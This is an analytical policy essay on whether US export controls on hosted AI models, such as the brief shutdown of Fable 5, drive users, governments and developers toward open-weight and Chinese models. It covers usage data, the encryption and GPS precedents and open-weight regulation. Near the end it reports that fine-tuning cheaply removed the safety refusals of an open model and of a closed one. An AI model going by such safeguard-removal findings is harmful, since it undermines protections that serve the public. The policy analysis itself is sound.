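When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, many of its users could go back to an older Claude model or try another American company's, which made little difference to security. Moving to open-weight models matters more, because when people run a model themselves, no provider monitors their prompts or can close their accounts.

Export controls can lead users to switch models, governments to pay for models of their own, and developers to release models or open offices elsewhere. Any of these can happen without the others. The public evidence about users is much better than the evidence about developers.

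### Users switching models

A company that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model within hours, for a reason Anthropic couldn't fix. Even after access returned, the company had reason to count the risk of another shutdown against American hosted models. A model on its own servers doesn't carry that risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that foreign governments and businesses learned from the order that depending on American AI is risky, and that the most available alternatives are Chinese and open. James Lewis of CEPA writes that European and Asian customers are already turning to "less erratic sources", but he gives no figures.

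Some of the best public data on usage comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from dozens of laboratories through a single connection. It measures usage in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. According to its *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% at the start of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026.

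The June order did not start this shift, which began earlier. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported in September that Chinese models had been ahead of American ones for 20 weeks in a row, which means they took the lead in late April. American companies began switching even earlier. *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Chinese models averaged 11% of these companies' tokens in the year before February 2026, then stayed above 30% every week from February 8 and peaked at 46%.

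The order could still have sped up the shift. A researcher could test this by comparing weekly usage before and after June 12 among Anthropic's customers and those of other American developers, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. A sharper drop at Anthropic would suggest that the shutdown drove people away. A general loss of trust in American suppliers would be harder to detect because it would affect both groups.

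Price and performance may explain two events in June that look like displacement. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order, and the web hosting company Vercel recorded faster adoption of it than of any other model that year. In the first full week, daily tokens rose about 27-fold and the number of customers about 80-fold. The model would probably have been popular without the order, since 许 reports that it came within a percentage point of Claude Opus 4.8 on a well-known test of AI agents, at about a fifth of the cost. The AI startup Lindy also moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June. Its chief executive attributed the decision to cost and expected to save millions of dollars within months.

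Closed models' use on OpenRouter grew even as they lost share to open-weight models, so the shift in share also doesn't mean that customers were abandoning them. Total traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens a week to 250 trillion during the year. Closed models' share fell from 69% to 22%, but the number of tokens they handled rose about fifteenfold, and they kept nearly three-quarters of spending. Much of the new traffic came from automated agents, which reread their own work many times, so small differences in price add up quickly.

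OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic and those that run downloaded models on their own servers, so they could miss displacement in either group.

### The House chairmen's report on Chinese models

In November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China committees reported that American startups and Fortune 500 companies were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models. They had opened their investigation in April, so members of Congress were worried about the trend before Lutnick imposed any restrictions.

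Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarizes their three main examples:

- **Airbnb** runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- **Anysphere**, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot AI. The public found out only when an independent developer identified the original.
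- **DoorDash** had put 25 families of Chinese models to significant use, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on running them.

The chairmen attribute adoption to cost, customization and performance close to that of the best models. They had given much the same reasons in a July letter to DoorDash, published in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, also blames cost. He says companies will ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost" (quoted in Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

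Companies would want open-weight models even if the US had never restricted a model, because they can customize them. Airbnb could fine-tune Qwen for its support work because Alibaba publishes the weights, whereas Anthropic doesn't give customers Fable 5's weights. A company that wants open weights is also likely to choose a Chinese model. The best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed.

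DoorDash estimated that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. With an 18-day shutdown of Fable 5, a company that needed six months to replace it would have regained access long before finishing, and one that had switched quickly could also switch back. This suggests that a short control probably displaces few users for long unless they expect another one.

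### Governments paying for their own models

A government that runs its tax office or hospitals on a foreign model has more to lose than a company if access is cut off, and may pay for a substitute even if the foreign model is better. French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that another country might switch off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They connect the June order with research on how states use control of a network's hubs to coerce others, and conclude that coercion encourages those subject to it to leave, and that repeated coercion speeds up their departure.

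Graylin and Rosenwasser think the exit began immediately. They describe three announcements as responses to American policy, namely an open model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published shortly afterward, a model from the Japanese laboratory Sakana, and GLM-5.2. That seems right about the marketing, since Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The order is much less likely to have caused anyone to build these models, because developers rarely train and release a capable model from scratch in a few days. Rio also built its model on Alibaba's Qwen, so the city still relied on foreign work.

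The largest national AI programs began before the order. The European Union announced InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion, in February 2025. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published an index of such programs in April 2026. About 70% of the projects in the index had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American.

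Attributing new spending to the order would require a budget or contract that a government changed after June, citing the shutdown as the reason. Macron's warning shows that leaders noticed the risk, but not that they changed their spending. If European ministries renew their contracts with American developers on the same terms, that would be evidence against displacement.

Fear of losing access can also push a government closer to Washington. The Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for a partnership that includes a huge AI campus. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that more countries may face such demands, because Washington can restore access to some and withhold it from others.

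### Why full self-sufficiency is out of reach for most states

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that few states could build a substitute for the best American models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and all 50 of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend it will pass $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs as much power as a small city.

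Europe's plans show how hard it is to replace American models. InvestAI would pay for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry. And because Europe would have to import the chips, a gigafactory that reduced its dependence on American models would make it dependent on American hardware, which Washington can also control.

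Catching up with last year's models is much cheaper. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that in 2026 a country could replicate a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 for less than $10 million. But its rivals may have newer models by then.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper protection for countries with little AI capability. For tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a government could run open-weight or licensed models on domestic servers for sensitive work. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost a few million more. The system could sort security alerts, review code and answer letters from taxpayers. If it used open weights, Washington could not switch it off. It would not match the best attackers' tools, so they also want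 governments to negotiate guaranteed access to frontier models.

This advice makes sense, and it limits how much government money the June order could shift away from American models. Most states that lose trust in those models will buy a fallback and keep using the American ones as long as they can.

### Developers releasing or locating elsewhere

An American developer that feared another order could launch its next model abroad, move research to a foreign office or publish the model's weights before BIS could stop it. Its foreign employees could also leave for countries where they would not lose access to their company's models.

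No public record shows an American developer moving a release, an office or staff abroad because of the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser make one of the fullest cases for displacement but name no developer that has done so. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide and later made its successor generally available. OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back for 12 days but did not move the release abroad.

Moving abroad would also be a poor way for a developer to escape an export control, because sending a model's weights abroad is an export. The developer would have to train a new model there, which would require a large supply of chips whose export the United States also controls.

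Staff can move more easily than weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that foreign-born people make up as much as 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford's AI Index, which found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in 2025 alone. With the number already falling, a further fall after June could have many causes.

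The absence of documented moves is good evidence that companies haven't shifted releases abroad, because a company can't launch a major model in secret. It is weaker evidence that staff and offices have stayed put. A researcher who decided in June to leave might need until the following year to find a job and get a visa, and might never explain the decision publicly. The Chinese developer Manus's move of its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 was easy to document, but a company that hires its next 50 engineers in London instead of San Francisco would attract much less attention.

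### Encryption and satellite navigation as precedents

People who expect controls to cause displacement often cite the encryption controls of the 1990s. The United States wanted to keep adversaries from hiding their communications, but Woodward and Rogoyski recount that knowledge of strong encryption spread through academic papers and open-source software. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so a foreign bank that couldn't buy an American product had many alternatives. The count doesn't show how many of those products existed because of the controls, since foreign companies would have made some of them anyway.

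The other common precedent is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterward it could still deny service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and argue that the possibility of denial alone led even allies to build alternatives.

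| | Encryption software | Satellite navigation | Hosted frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a substitute takes | A published method and skilled programmers | Billions of dollars and many years | Billions of dollars, spent again for each new generation |
| Who has built one | Companies in dozens of countries | Europe, Russia and China | Companies in the United States and China |
| Whether users can keep a copy | Yes | No | No, unless the developer publishes the weights |

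Encryption is a good parallel for open-weight models, which anyone can copy almost for free, but a poor one for hosted models like Fable 5. A small company could write an encryption program from a published algorithm, but it couldn't build a frontier model from a research paper. Encryption customers could also turn to suppliers in many countries, while a customer who leaves American frontier models has mainly Chinese ones to choose from. Displacement is therefore less likely than it was with encryption, but worse for the US government when it happens.

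GPS is closer to a hosted model because users depend on a service that its owner can turn off. The precedent also suggests that lifting a control doesn't end the fear of it. Europe went ahead with Galileo after the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal. Governments may likewise keep preparing for another shutdown even though Lutnick withdrew the June controls. Their fear is reasonable because he kept the right to reimpose them.

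But what users need from a navigation system is fairly stable. When Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, they still needed an accurate position, as they had in 2000. A language model that took a government 16 years to build would be too outdated to be useful. Users also didn't abandon GPS for Galileo, and many phones now use both. Similarly, a company or ministry would likely keep an open-weight model ready while continuing to pay for an American one.

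### Warnings about China and the replies

Woodward and Rogoyski cite a July article from the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, titled "Ad Hoc US AI Model Controls Could Help China." Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that countries that fear losing access to American AI may turn elsewhere, probably to China. It adds that the United States would lose diplomatic and financial influence as well as customers.

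One reply is that Chinese models are not good enough to replace the best American ones. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months. It uses this to argue that restrictions delay others only briefly, but the same gap gives customers a reason to stay with American models. Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 on some cyber tests, but by then Anthropic had released a newer model.

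This reply works for demanding tasks but is much weaker for routine ones. A security team searching a browser for unknown flaws wants the best model it can get, and a delay of several months matters. Airbnb doesn't need a frontier model to summarize phone calls, and if it found a cheaper model adequate, it might not switch back to a better American one.

The ban was also short, and few customers had come to depend on Fable 5 before it began. These are good reasons to doubt that the June order itself moved large numbers of users. Repeated orders still might, because customers would start to plan for the next one.

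Chinese models also carry political risks. Beijing's draft export list, Announcement No. 48, would require licenses for some transfers of advanced models. The House chairmen report that some new Chinese model licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's release of free models to Huawei's sale of telecom equipment. It argues that China gives away the weights, sells the technology around them and benefits from customers' dependence.

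In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a settled commitment, but Webster points out that Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable. A country that adopts Chinese models to escape American controls could therefore find that the next generation is closed.

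A hospital in Brazil with a copy of Kimi K3 and enough chips to run it could keep using that model even if Beijing restricted future releases, though it would lose access to better ones. This is why Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store lawfully obtained weights and maintain the hardware to run them, instead of assuming that a download site will always be available.

### What controls can reach once weights are public

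In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that a developer loses control of its model once it publishes the weights. He argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints".

Chips are an obvious thing to control. Anyone can copy a file of weights, but running the largest models takes dozens of expensive chips, which are easier to track. BIS's November rule on data centers uses this approach, although BIS wrote it mainly to limit large Chinese customers, not to stop hackers. But smaller models keep improving, and some already run on a laptop. A control on large data centers therefore can't stop a criminal with one modest machine, though it can slow someone who wants to run thousands of attacks at once.

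Hosting companies are another possible chokepoint, because many people rent access to an open-weight model instead of running it themselves. Published weights are outside the EAR, so a government would probably need another law to make hosts monitor their customers, and that law might not reach hosts in other countries.

### Whether restricting open weights could reduce safety

In July, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, two groups objected after reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, wanted safeguards to depend on a model's capabilities and use rather than on whether its weights were public. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Both groups had a commercial interest in open models. OpenAI and Anthropic,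 which had a commercial interest in limiting those models, were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if a government restricts open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unofficial tools, foreign cloud services and smuggled chips. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI, even if there were fewer legal ways to get it. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is particularly concerned about poorer countries, where few organizations can train their own models and open weights are one of the main ways to get advanced AI.

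His evidence comes from other kinds of restriction. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organizations had banned. These examples show that people get around rules, but not that the rules did more harm than good. Smugglers may have gotten fewer chips than they would have bought legally.

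The argument is also stronger for ordinary users than for attackers. If Washington banned Chinese open-weight models, law-abiding American security companies would delete their copies, while criminals would keep using theirs. Some employees at other organizations would run the models secretly, where nobody could check for mistakes. But attackers who download a model already work without supervision, so a ban would not make them harder to monitor.

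An article in Tech Policy Press argues that governments should include open-weight models in safety reviews and ban those that fail. It rejects the objection that users can remove these models' safeguards, because they can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too. In an experiment Gomes cites, researchers weakened a closed OpenAI model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

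That comparison understates the difference. OpenAI can close the account of anyone who retrains its model for harmful purposes and improve its checks on training data. Z.ai can't do either once someone has downloaded GLM-5.3. The House chairmen report that removing the model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny.

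A review before publication could therefore do some good, because a government can still stop a domestic developer then. A ban after publication would mostly affect people who obey it. But a review would reach only developers in countries that required one, and if only American developers had to wait, more users might choose Chinese models in the meantime. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models. The House chairmen also want an American open-weight program, along with a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and some critical infrastructure. An American alternative would offer the low cost and customization that attract companies to Chinese models, but its developers would have to make safeguards that survive retraining, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.
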